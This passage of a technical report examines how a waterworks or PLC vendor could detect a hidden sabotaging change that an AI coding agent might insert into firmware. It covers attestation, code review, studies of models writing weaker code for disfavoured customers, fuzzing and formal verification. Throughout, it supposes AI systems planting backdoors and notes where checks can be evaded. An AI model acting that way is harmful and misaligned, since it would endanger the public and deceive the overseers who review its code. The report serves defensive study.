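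Few products let outsiders rebuild the software from source and reproduce the measurement that attestation should report. *They don't care about this* examined 115 deployments of software in trusted execution environments, areas that a processor isolates from the rest of the computer. Remote attestation is central to the security case for such software. Only 27 of the deployments came with both source code and something to compare a rebuild with. The researchers reproduced the expected measurement for ten, and for three of those they needed unpublished information from the developers. Of 12 developers they interviewed, 10 said their projects neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility.

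These were mainly server and cloud products, so the percentages don't apply to PLCs. PLC vendors probably do no better, though, since most keep their source code secret. At least each waterworks wouldn't have to rebuild the firmware itself, because a few skilled people could do it and publish the values for everyone else.

For closed firmware, an attested build could supply the reference value. In the version that *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes, the hardware signs a report on three values, calculated from private source code $S$, private build settings and the resulting executable $B$:

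$$d = (H(S),\ H(\text{settings}),\ \text{meas}(B))$$

Here $\text{meas}(B)$ is the measurement that a device running $B$ should report. The customer receives the three values but neither the source code nor the executable. If the tank's PLC reports $\text{meas}(B)$, the waterworks can link its running firmware to the source code with hash $H(S)$, which might be a revision that an outside laboratory has reviewed. This works only if the builder calculates the measurement the same way the PLC does.

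### Start-up, running memory and control flow

Because measured boot examines software only as it loads, researchers have looked for ways to attest a device while it is working.

The device can hash its program memory whenever the verifier asks. According to *SMARM+* (Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon, 2026), the main difficulty is that malicious code can move during the measurement, from memory the device has not yet hashed to memory it has already hashed. Older methods prevent this by disabling interrupts, the signals that let urgent tasks take over the processor. Nothing else can then run until the hash is finished, including the scan cycle that should stop the pump.

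An existing method called SMARM divides the memory into $n$ blocks and hashes them in a secret random order, letting other tasks run between blocks. Malicious code small enough to fit in one block can keep moving, but it doesn't know which block comes next. If it moves to a random block each time, each measurement misses it with probability $1 - 1/n$, and the chance that it escapes all $n$ measurements is

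$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^n \approx \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

when $n$ is large. A 37% chance of escape is far too high for one round, but seven rounds reduce it to $0.37^7$, or slightly less than one in a thousand.

Small blocks interrupt the control program only briefly, but the device must keep a longer secret order in protected storage, about $n \log_2 n$ bits for $n$ blocks. For 256 MB of memory in 4 KB blocks, that is 65,536 entries of 16 bits each, or 128 KB. Laohajirapan and Rattanavipanon tested SMARM with two real-time operating systems, FreeRTOS and Zephyr, and found that large blocks badly disturbed real-time tasks. They propose two variants that need less protected storage but take somewhat more running time and energy.

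A hash of memory can also miss an intruder who changes no code. Some attacks exploit a flaw to make a program's existing instructions run in the wrong order. Control-flow attestation checks for departures from the intended order. *RunPBA* (Cirne, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) does this using a feature of some newer ARM microcontrollers that checks jumps and returns between parts of a program. It slowed two collections of test programs by 1.1% and 4.7% on average. The feature doesn't prevent every attack that strings together whole functions. When the paper was written, only two processor designs, the Cortex-M85 and Cortex-M52, had the feature, and few installed PLCs are likely to contain either.

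A verifier may want evidence about one action, such as the comparison of the water level with H. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents a system that reports whether a chosen function ran correctly and produced a given output. Earlier systems of this type had to run the function without interruption. This one lets the operating system interrupt it, but monitors the function's data for interference and records when each interruption occurred and how long it lasted. The timing matters because malicious software could leave the function intact but delay a correct decision to stop the pump by a minute, making it of little use.

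A hidden change in the patch's source code would pass all of these checks, because it belongs to the approved program.

### Between the check and the use

If the tank's PLC passes attestation at 9:00 and the water reaches H at 9:40, the operator is relying on a check that is 40 minutes old. Security engineers call this gap the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Cirne and colleagues point out that an attacker could compromise a device after one measurement and remove every trace before the next, so both reports would be clean.

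Birkholz and colleagues accept that the gap between a device's report and its current state never closes completely, because the state can change immediately after the device signs. A verifier can only limit how old a report may be. Attesting every minute instead of every hour shortens the gap, but only if the device measures its software again each time. Signing the same start-up measurement every minute shows that the device still responds and has not restarted into different software, but it doesn't show what has happened in memory since start-up.

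Restarting the PLC would force a new start-up measurement, but a plant that runs continuously can't restart it every hour. Control-flow attestation narrows the gap by monitoring the program as it runs, though it covers only the departures it was built to detect.

### Attestation designed for PLCs

Attestation usually assumes a protected chip or processor feature, which many installed PLCs lack. *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2021) describes two alternatives that don't need this hardware. Software attestation measures how long the device takes to compute a checksum of its memory, since a device hiding altered code should take longer. This generally requires access to the firmware, which PLC makers are unlikely to give. Behavioural attestation compares the PLC's commands with a model of what it should do, without modifying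 the PLC.

*PAtt* (Ghaeini, Chan and colleagues, 2019) is an early system that checks both a PLC's code and the behaviour of the machinery it controls. The PLC measures its program and data in memory and uses the result to choose between slightly different sequences of operations. The differences do not affect the industrial process, but each sequence leaves a recognisable pattern in the sensor readings. A verifier can recover the measurement from that pattern and use the same readings to check whether the physical process is behaving properly. On a real PLC controlling a robot arm, *PAtt* detected the tested attacks with 97% accuracy.

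A robot arm makes many small movements that can be reordered. The tank has one pump that is either on or off, so few such patterns are possible. An accuracy of 97% may also be too low for routine use. If the false alarm rate were near 3%, hourly checks of a PLC would produce a false alarm about every day and a half.

Chen and colleagues attested controllers using only their behaviour, in a small but real water-treatment plant with six Rockwell PLCs, 36 sensors and 30 actuators. They used copies of the control programs to generate many combinations of inputs and the resulting commands, and trained neural networks to predict the commands. Separate small computers could then compare the predictions with what the PLCs did. In the test, the method detected all 120 code changes that affected the PLCs' behaviour.

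This approach suits the tank's patch because the patch is supposed to leave the control of the pump alone, and the model comes from the control logic rather than the firmware. If the patched firmware kept the pump running at H, the command would differ from the prediction. However, the alarm would come only when the firmware misbehaved, so a change waiting for a rare condition would go undetected until that condition occurred. The comparison also needs a level reading that the firmware can't falsify. If the AI system had put the hidden change into the control logic used to train the model, the prediction could contain the same fault.

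### TrustZone and the scan cycle

Many newer PLCs contain ARM processors, which often support TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor's work between a normal world, which runs the ordinary operating system, and a secure world, which the normal world cannot read or change. Li, Mashima and colleagues (2024), in *On Practicality of Using ARM TrustZone Trusted Execution Environment*, tried moving the scan cycle into the secure world so that it would stay intact even if an intruder took over the ordinary operating system.

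In the simpler design, only the control logic runs in the secure world. Sensor readings still arrive through the normal world, where an intruder could change the water-level reading before the control logic receives it. The fuller design also moves the encrypted communication with sensors and actuators into the secure world.

This protection uses some of the time available for each scan. The processor has to switch between the normal and secure worlds, and the normal world waits while the secure one works. The secure operating system that the team used can run only one thread of a program at a time. In the fuller design, the secure world collects the readings, runs the logic and sends the commands one after another, so having many networked sensors leaves less time before the next scan is due. ARM designed TrustZone for secrecy and integrity rather than real-time control, and Li and colleagues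 discuss this secure operating system as a bottleneck for large plants. They tested their designs with OpenPLC, an open-source PLC program, on a Raspberry Pi 3B slowed to 600 MHz and limited to two processor cores to resemble a commercial PLC.

They also assumed that the people and engineering stations supplying the control logic were trustworthy and that somebody had checked the code first. If an AI system had written a hidden change into that logic, the secure world would protect the change from interference along with the rest of the logic.

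### AMORT-V1

PLCs stay in service so long that they will need signatures quantum computers can't forge, and these can take much more work to compute. In an earlier study of OpenPLC, hash-based signing took up 88% to 99% of each attestation round trip. *AMORT-V1* (Das, Agendia et al., 2026) reduces this work by signing reports in batches.

The PLC and a central computer first agree on a secret key. The PLC then gives each report a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. The central computer checks the tag and adds the report to a batch. After $k$ reports, it signs one checkpoint covering the whole batch and writes it to permanent storage. Each checkpoint contains the hash of the previous one, so nobody can later remove a batch without breaking the chain of hashes.

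Because the central computer holds the shared key, it could also forge a report. The PLC therefore adds a second tag with a key that only it holds, and releases that key after the central computer has signed the checkpoint. An outside auditor can then use this key to confirm that the report came from the PLC. The signed checkpoint has already fixed the report's contents, so the released key no longer helps a forger.

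The central computer's cost per report is roughly

$$\text{cost}(k) = 2.81 + \frac{4495}{k} \text{ microseconds}$$

where 2.81 is the work on each individual report and 4,495 is the cost of one checkpoint, nearly all of it for the write to storage. With 64 reports in a batch, this gives about 73 microseconds per report. With 4,096, it gives about 4, and the measured figure was 4.96, compared with 4,354 for signing and storing every report separately.

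With larger batches, a missing report may stay hidden for longer. If reports arrive at a total rate of $r$ per second and each batch holds $k$ of them, an auditor may have to wait up to $k/r$ seconds for the checkpoint that exposes the gap. For five PLCs that each report once a second, this is about 13 seconds with batches of 64 but almost 14 minutes with batches of 4,096. A waterworks with only a few controllers would probably choose small batches, since larger ones would save it little work.

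Das and colleagues tested the system on seven Raspberry Pi 5 computers, five of which served as physical OpenPLC devices. They measured its effect on control timing on one of the other two, which also ran OpenPLC and had to complete each cycle within 10 milliseconds. That computer met the deadline in all 210,000 cycles, and its slowest response took 0.317 milliseconds.

AMORT-V1 makes frequent signing practical, but frequent measurement is still slow. The timing test did not show this because it used a stored 4 KB summary of the software state. Hashing the complete installation on the five OpenPLC devices (6,239 files, 355 MB) took 392 milliseconds, or 39 control cycles, when the files were already in memory and 8.35 seconds, or 835 control cycles, when they had to be read from storage. A device with a spare processor core could do the hashing in the background, but the software might then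 change during the measurement.

The design also assumes that the program taking the measurements reports them accurately, and it does not cover attacks on memory after the measurement. Das and colleagues state that the system authenticates a PLC's report about its software but does not guarantee that the report is correct.

### The signing hardware and its maker

The verifier can't inspect the chip that signs the report, so it relies on a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches that a public key belongs to a genuine device and that only the device holds the matching secret key. Birkholz and colleagues examine how this trust depends on the factory. If the manufacturer generates the secret key on another machine and then copies it into the chip, anyone who copies the key while it is outside the chip can sign false reports. A chip that generates its own key avoids this problem, but the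 factory must still certify the right public key.

If the verifier accepts every device with a certificate from the manufacturer, it will accept a report from an identical PLC that an intruder bought. The waterworks can avoid this by keeping a list of its own PLCs' public keys, but it has to update the list whenever an engineer replaces a unit, even in the middle of the night.

Software must also be unable to tamper with the part of the device that measures it, because a TPM will sign the record even if it is incomplete.

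In 2025, researchers published physical attacks on Intel and AMD server hardware that also undermined attestation, SecurityWeek reported. Both companies replied that such attacks were out of scope (Intel, *TEE.fail*, 2025; AMD, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The attacks targeted server processors, not PLC chips, but a server processor may well produce the attested build that supplies a PLC's reference value. An unattended pumping station is also easier to enter than most data centres, so trust in a PLC's attestation report depends partly on a locked cabinet.

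### What the operator of the tank learns

When the PLC returns a valid report with the value 15, the operator learns that the device holding that key started the firmware approved under that value, provided the hardware and the measuring code are sound. If an independent rebuild supplied the value, the operator also knows which source code the firmware came from. Attestation doesn't show whether that source code will stop the pump at H. *They don't care about this* makes the same point about cloud software, where a valid report doesn't show that the code is free of backdoors.

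Disconnecting a PLC that fails attestation may stop a pump at the wrong moment, so the operator's decision is harder than shutting a suspicious laptop out of an office network. The failure may only mean that somebody forgot to add an update to the list of approved software. An alarm and a visit from an engineer would usually be a better first response than an automatic shutdown.

Attestation could be most useful after somebody has found a hidden change by other means. If a reviewer discovers one in a patch a year after it was installed, a waterworks with 200 pumping stations can request measurements from every controller and identify which ones started the affected version, instead of relying on maintenance records. These reports would also help an attacker find vulnerable controllers, so the waterworks should encrypt them and restrict who can read them.

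## Reading the source code for hidden changes

If the AI system wrote a hidden change into the source code, the tank's patch can pass every correspondence check and still contain that change. Somebody then has to find it by reading the code or by running programs that search for flaws.

### Mistakes and deliberate flaws

A deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake. The tank's control logic should switch the pump off when $X \ge H$, but suppose the program has $X > H$ instead. If the sensor reports whole centimetres, the pump now runs until the water is one centimetre above the mark. Programmers often mix up these two signs, but someone who wanted the tank to overfill slightly could write the same line, so a reviewer can't tell from the line alone whether the flaw was deliberate.

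A reviewer can still work out what the line does. An extra centimetre is harmless in a tank with plenty of room above H but serious in a tank with none. Either way, the program does something the operator didn't ask for, so the reviewer can reject the line without accusing anyone. The reviewer can also remove code whose purpose they can't explain if the request didn't call for it.

Accidental flaws are so common in AI-written code that finding one is weak evidence of bad intent. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a test of four models on 200 tasks. The models' code worked 83% to 95% of the time, but only 24% to 36% of it both worked and avoided the security flaw that the task tested for. Checkmarx, a security company, paid for the study but says it did not design the tests. Veracode (2026), another security company, reported in October that AI-written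 code passed its security tests 62% of the time on average and 73% of the time for the best models.

A rough calculation shows how little a flaw reveals about intent. Suppose honest authors leave a flaw in 38% of programs, in line with Veracode's average, and one author in 1,000 is hostile and always leaves one. The chance that a flawed program came from a hostile author is then

$$\frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.38} \approx 0.0026$$

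or about 1 in 380. Finding the flaw has raised the suspicion less than threefold. If honest authors left flaws in only 1% of programs, the chance would be about 1 in 11. A flaw will therefore become better evidence of intent as models make fewer accidental ones.

If a flaw was an honest mistake, the vendor can correct the line, but if it was deliberate, the vendor should re-examine everything the same author wrote. Since the line alone doesn't reveal intent, a cautious vendor would decide how far to search based on the possible damage. Better evidence of intent has to come from outside the file, such as a record of what the agent was doing or a comparison of many programs by the same model.

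### How developers review AI-written code

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding agents. Of the 202 who answered the question, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Reviewers also found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code (51%) and to review large changes or changes spread over several files (55%). Half agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

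The survey also covered the actions agents take while they work, such as running commands and installing components. These actions can have effects that never appear in the code under review. For example, an agent could alter the firmware by changing a build setting that isn't in the patch the reviewer reads. Of the 203 respondents, 41 (20%) logged or audited agents' actions. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

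About a third of the respondents worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. This group approved six of the seven types of action in the survey without close review more often than the other respondents did. That is discouraging for critical infrastructure such as waterworks, although the category is much broader than industrial controllers.

Agents also often change more than the request calls for, and 51% of respondents gave this as a reason for stepping in. An extra edit in the tank's patch is therefore not, by itself, a sign of hostility. The reviewer should still remove it or ask for a reason, since a hidden change would also be an extra edit.

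Wu and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, mainly LinkedIn, and through Prolific, a paid research platform. They collected the answers in August and September 2026 and published them in November. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions, after discarding 251 because the respondents had finished suspiciously fast. The sample is not representative of all developers, and nearly two-thirds lived in the United States. The answers are self-reports, so the 69% reflects a widely shared opinion and does not measure how much code a person can review.

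*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined records of agent-written changes to public GitHub projects. In mid-2025, projects accepted more than half of these changes without human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for changes written by people.

However, the reviewer was often not independent. For 40.1% of the agents' changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure for changes written by people was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether this developer counts as an independent reviewer.

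This developer is a reasonable reviewer for catching honest mistakes in the tank's patch, since he didn't write the code. He may still miss an error that comes from his own misunderstanding, because he wrote the request. If he is an insider who asked the agent for a hidden change, his approval is worthless. To protect against this, a vendor needs a second person who can see both the request on file and the patch.

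### Qwen3-Coder and the named customer

Reviewers can tell whether a program's author treats some customers worse than others only by comparing many programs written under controlled conditions. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, October 2026) reported that Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. The figure comes from *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), a study by Hirundo, a company that also publishes a modified version of the model.

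Hirundo repeatedly asked Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service, which let users sign up, log in and store a private secret. The requests differed only in the phrase that named the customer in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The model wrote 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. Hirundo then ran the apps and tried ready-made attacks on them from BaxBench, a public benchmark. It counted an app as hackable if at least one attack succeeded.

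The attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one, a gap of 11 percentage points. The 19% in the headlines is the relative increase. Nearly half the apps for the Hong Kong group let any user read everyone else's secrets, compared with about a third of those for neutral customers. Telling the model to write secure code did not help. With that instruction, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% of those for neutral customers.

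With 190 apps in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two contractors runs from 1 to 21 percentage points. The gap is probably real for this task, but its size is very uncertain, and it is unclear how far the gap extends to other work. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), a review of the study, Hirundo tested only one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap in a sample of 11. By November 1 the reviewers had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

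Hirundo also counted every app that ran, whereas BaxBench's ranking counts only apps that pass a full check of their functions. Luria explains that the stricter rule would have excluded most of what this small model writes. The results therefore include apps that a careful customer would not have put into service.

Two earlier studies make it less likely that the result is a fluke. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with an American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130% when the customer was a US federal agency. Two other Chinese models showed smaller increases, the fourth showed none, and Claude's score fell by 18%. Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs listed in the technical appendix for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. The tests also included a US power-grid operator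 as a customer.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) comes closest to the tank example. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, wrote code with severe vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt named no customer and 27.2% of the time when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Another AI model judged the code and was right about 91% of the time on a sample that a person also scored. Its error rate is about as large as the gap between the two results, but errors that affect both groups equally wouldn't create a gap.

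None of these studies shows intent. Luria argues that the gap is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because it disappeared when Hirundo retrained the model. Its disappearance may show where the tendency is stored, but accidental habits are stored in the weights too. According to the November review, Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that the study cannot establish whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. In some other comparisons, the retrained model still wrote weaker code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer.

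Booz Allen also says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this affected its code.

Even without knowing whether a flaw was deliberate, a vendor can take the easy precaution of leaving the customer's identity out of its requests. An agent can patch network code without being told which town or country will use it. To test whether the model writes worse code for some customers, the vendor can have it write the same patch many times with different customers named and compare the flaws.

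People other than the model's developers could also introduce such a tendency. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) showed that an outsider can sometimes corrupt self-modifying coding agents so that later versions write vulnerable code on ordinary tasks.

### Static analysis, testing and AI reviewers

Static analysis uses a program to examine source code without running it. A static analyser might follow a number from an incoming network message through the firmware and warn if the code uses it without checking its size. It can check every line of every patch. But it looks for types of mistake that somebody has described in advance, and no general rule about C programs requires a pump to stop at H. Booz Allen reports that the Chinese models' code often contained exploitable flaws that standard security scanners missed.

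Fuzzing is a common form of testing that runs a program on many random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, used it to compare AI-written and human-written software. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write new C versions of ten standard Linux programs from their manuals, and fuzzed both the new versions and the existing ones.

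The AI-written programs were typically as reliable as the human-written ones, and often more reliable. They had fewer memory errors, a frequent cause of security holes in C programs, but were more likely to hang, for example in an endless loop. A hang is serious in a controller because it sets off the watchdog timer and the program no longer controls the pump.

This is reassuring about honest mistakes but much less informative about hidden changes, because firmware can keep the pump running at H without crashing or hanging. A fuzzer would detect this only if an engineer had also configured it to check the pump command against the water level.

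Even with that check, testing covers a tiny part of what could happen. A network message of just eight bytes can take $2^{64}$ forms, and trying them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years, so testers try a sample. If $n$ random tests all pass, they can be 95% confident that the program fails on fewer than about $3/n$ of inputs drawn in the same way. A million passes would put the limit at three in a million. That is reassuring if failures depend on chance, but not if someone who knows about a hidden change can send the one message that triggers it. Ruling out such a message requires a proof that covers every input.

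AI reviewers can search for problems that no one has written a rule for, and they have become very effective on embedded software. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forescout used an AI system to examine ten popular TCP/IP stacks, the software devices use to send and receive network messages. They found 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours and estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without AI.

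The tank's patch changes this type of software. At that speed, a vendor could have an AI system search the whole network component, not just the changed lines, before each release. The system would not need to distinguish mistakes from hidden changes, since the vendor would want to remove both.

### Estimating what remains

Finding 99 vulnerabilities does not show how many are left. Seven of the ten stacks came from Forescout's earlier vulnerability research, so specialists had already looked for flaws in most of this software.

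The share of flaws that a review finds can be calculated only if the total is known. In DARPA's contest, the organisers had planted the flaws, so they could tell that the systems missed 14% of them. That rate may not hold for deliberately hidden changes, because an author who wants a change to go unnoticed has reason to choose a kind that reviewers seldom find.

When nobody knows the total, the overlap between two reviewers gives a rough estimate. Suppose one finds 20 flaws in the tank's firmware, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second reviewer found a quarter of the first one's flaws, so he probably finds about a quarter of all flaws, and his 15 suggest a total of 60. In general,

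$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers each reviewer found and $m$ is the number they both found. Together the two have found 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

*Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives an example in which this estimate would be high. The source is a single post on a programmers' website, and false alarms would also reduce the overlap. Still, a vendor that relied on only one of the models would have missed most of what the other two reported.

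The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If both reviewers list the same 20 flaws, it gives a total of 20, which implies that none remain. This may be true, or the reviewers may be good at finding the same kinds of flaws. A hidden change that neither can recognise does not affect the estimate.

### Reviewers related to the author

Two copies of the same AI model are likely to produce similar lists for this reason. If a model learned an unsafe way of handling network messages from its training examples, it may use that method when writing a patch and fail to flag it when reviewing one.

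Wang and colleagues found near-identical pieces of insecure code in unrelated public software projects, and they suggest that the projects used the same AI models rather than the same programmers. This shows a shared weakness in writing code and is indirect evidence of how well a model reviews code by related models. A reviewer that has learned the same insecure pattern is a poor choice for finding it.

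As with two compilers written by one model, the problem is worse if the model is hostile, because the reviewer may then share the author's aims. The vendor should choose a reviewing model from a different developer and check that neither model was built on the other or on a shared earlier model. Product names don't reliably show this. Luria points out that the coding model in Cursor, a programming tool, is built on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A vendor could easily use Cursor to write a patch and Kimi to review it, and wrongly believe the review was independent.

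Few developers seem to have a second reviewer check AI-written code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 21% relied on another developer and 12% on another AI tool.

An engineer who knows the plant is a more independent reviewer than any second model, but has time to read only a little code. Wang and colleagues also found that AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread to more files when review was shallow, so skimming everything is a bad use of that time. For the tank, the engineer should read the code that can change the level reading or the pump command, and leave the rest to the AI reviewers and other tools. The vendor can make this easier by refusing any patch longer than the repair requires.

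## Formal verification of what the code does

Tests can miss the one network message that makes the tank's firmware keep the pump running at H. Formal verification can rule out all such messages by proving a statement about everything the program could do. But somebody has to write that statement, and a program can satisfy it while doing things that nobody thought to forbid.

### Specification, model and proof

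A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. For the tank it can be a single line. In every scan $t$,

$$X_t \ge H \;\Rightarrow\; Y_t = \text{off}$$

where $X_t$ is the level reading and $Y_t$ the pump command.

A model is a mathematical description of how the program runs, including what each type of instruction does to the stored values. People write the model, usually once for a whole programming language, and may describe the real machine incorrectly. A proof uses fixed rules of logic to show that the specification follows from the model, in steps small enough for a computer to check. The trusted computing base is everything that has to be right for the proved statement to hold on the actual device, including the model, the program that checks the proof and normally the hardware.

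Each test runs the program on one set of inputs, and testers can try only a sample of the possible sets. A proof avoids this limit by covering whole ranges of values at once.

### A proof for the tank

Suppose the control logic stores a single flag, $F$, to remember that the tank is full. The pump should stop at H and restart only when the level has dropped to a lower mark, L. On each scan the program does this:

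$$F_t = \begin{cases} \text{set} & \text{if } X_t \ge H \\ \text{clear} & \text{if } X_t \le L \\ F_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad Y_t = \begin{cases} \text{off} & \text{if } F_t \text{ is set} \\ \text{on} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proof of the rule about H has two cases, which cover every possible reading. If $X_t \ge H$, the program sets the flag, so the command is off, whatever the flag was before. If $X_t < H$, the rule does not apply.

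The restart rule is harder to verify because it depends on past levels. The pump has to stay off from the moment the level reaches H until it falls to L, which may take any number of scans. Proofs of this kind use an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every scan keeps true. Here the invariant is that if the level has reached H since the program started and has not fallen to L since then, the flag is set.

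1. Before the first scan the level has not reached H, so the invariant demands nothing and holds.
2. Suppose it holds after some scan, and look at the next reading. At H or above, the program sets the flag. At L or below, the level has fallen and the invariant again demands nothing. In between, the program leaves the flag alone, which was already right.
3. The invariant therefore holds after the next scan too, and by repetition after every scan.

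Now suppose the AI system wrote this program except that the pump keeps running at H when a stored counter has a particular value. The first case of the proof then fails, because one branch ends with the pump on. The rule is false of this program, so no valid proof of it exists. Nobody has to find the trigger or guess at motives. Writing $X > H$ by mistake would make the proof fail in the same way, at the reading $X = H$. Unless the proof checker has an error, the result does not depend on who wrote the program or how clever they were.

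A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program may be wrong or the author may just not have found the right invariant, and a reviewer can't tell which from the failure alone.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to the sensor reading $X$. If the sensor sticks a centimetre below H, the pump can flood the street without breaking the rule. A rule about the actual water level would also require models of the sensor and the plant, which someone would have to check against the real tank.

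The rule doesn't cover the operator's screen, so firmware can pass verification while showing a half-full tank as the real one fills. A program that never switches the pump on also passes, even though it would leave the town without water. The omission that is easiest to overlook may be the value of H. If the program keeps H in memory and a network message can change it, the program will still satisfy the rule with whatever value is stored. The specification has to fix H or state who may change it.

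Adding a rule for each of these helps, but only against the things somebody has thought of. A more ambitious approach is to specify everything the program does. The seL4 project did this for a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program on the machine may access. Its functional correctness proof shows that the C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more". A hidden addition to the verified code would break that proof. But this approach requires a specification of the whole kernel, which people then have to read.

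Another seL4 result, the integrity proof, may be more useful for the tank's patch. It shows that a program running on the kernel can't modify data without permission. If the vendor had put the network code and the pump code in separate compartments, a hidden change in the network code could not have overwritten the pump command, and nobody would have needed to specify the network code. However, the compartments have to be set up properly, and the network code could still pass on a false instruction, such as a new value for H, through any channel it is allowed to use.

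Much network hardware writes directly into memory without going through the processor. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says the proofs assume that such devices are absent or well behaved, and that developers should verify the drivers that control them. Isolation alone is therefore not enough if the AI system's patch changes one of those drivers.

### From source code to executable

A proof about source code helps the town only if the executable behaves like the source. Diverse double-compiling gives evidence of that by comparing compilers, and two other methods can prove it.

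One is to prove the compiler correct. CompCert is a C compiler for life-critical software, and its developers proved its central theorem with Rocq (formerly Coq), a proof assistant, which is a program that helps people construct proofs and then checks them. Roughly, the theorem is that if the compiler turns source code $S$ into assembly code $C$ without reporting an error, then whatever $C$ observably does is something $S$ allowed. It follows that any rule proved about the source also holds for the compiled code:

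$$\text{all behaviours of } S \text{ lie in } \Sigma \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the behaviour of } C \text{ lies in } \Sigma$$

where $\Sigma$ is the set of acceptable behaviours, for instance those in which the pump is off at H.

"Observable" means the program's inputs and outputs, its accesses to specially marked memory, and whether and how it ends. Firmware usually switches equipment through such memory, so the theorem covers the pump command. It does not cover running time, so compiled code that sends the right command after the watchdog timer has expired still satisfies the theorem, and a PLC vendor has to deal with timing separately. The theorem also does not cover programs that do something the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Source-level verification tools normally check for that first.

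CompCert compiles code in 15 passes, and its developers proved each one correct separately. The code it produces for 64-bit ARM chips runs about 10% slower than GCC's output at its first optimisation level, which seems acceptable for a pump controller.

seL4's developers took the other route. They compile the kernel with an ordinary compiler and then have an automatic tool prove that this particular executable does what the C code does. They had tried CompCert. According to a post on the project's forum, *Compiling seL4 with CompCert*, the kernel ran more slowly, but the larger problem was that CompCert's proof uses a different logic and may rest on different assumptions about what C programs mean. Two proofs only join up if they share a model in the middle, and here nobody could be sure that they did.

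The two routes also differ in how well they protect against a corrupted toolchain. CompCert's theorem concerns the compiler as its developers wrote it. Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that tampering with the compiler's executable voids every guarantee. seL4's check examines the compiler's output, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being trustworthy, but it works only on some processor types and with the right build settings.

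Silva and Pereira propose a third method, in which one program computes a large number from the source code and another computes one from the compiled code. Each construct contributes a prime raised to a power, where the prime represents the construct's position and the exponent represents its type. If $a$, $+$ and $b$ have the codes 4, 3 and 7, the expression $a + b$ becomes $2^4 \times 3^3 \times 5^7 = 33{,}750{,}000$. If the two numbers match, the compiler added and dropped nothing. So far their compiler handles a subset of C that excludes pointer arithmetic, which real firmware uses routinely.

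### What each project assumes

According to CompCert's manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved correct. The unproved part includes some early simplification of the source text. The proof also doesn't cover the outside preprocessor, assembler and linker that CompCert relies on, although the commercial tool Valex can compare the finished executable with CompCert's assembly code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything else a user has to trust, including Rocq's proof checker, the step that converts the proved compiler into an OCaml program, the OCaml compiler, and CompCert's own description of each processor.

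seL4's list is shorter but closer to the hardware. The project assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code are correct (for ARM, with a similar number elsewhere), and that about 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel into a proper starting state. It assumes that the hardware works as described and that nobody has tampered with it, and that the code managing the processor's caches does its job. The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long the kernel takes.

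The seL4 team writes that assumptions are not limitations, because a short list shows people where to look. That is fair when the authors are honest, but if the author is hostile, the same list shows where a hidden change could go without breaking the proof. An independent reviewer would have to read those 1,500 or so unverified lines. That is far less work than also reading the roughly 10,000 lines of verified code, though boot code and assembly are unpleasant to review.

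### What went wrong in verified software

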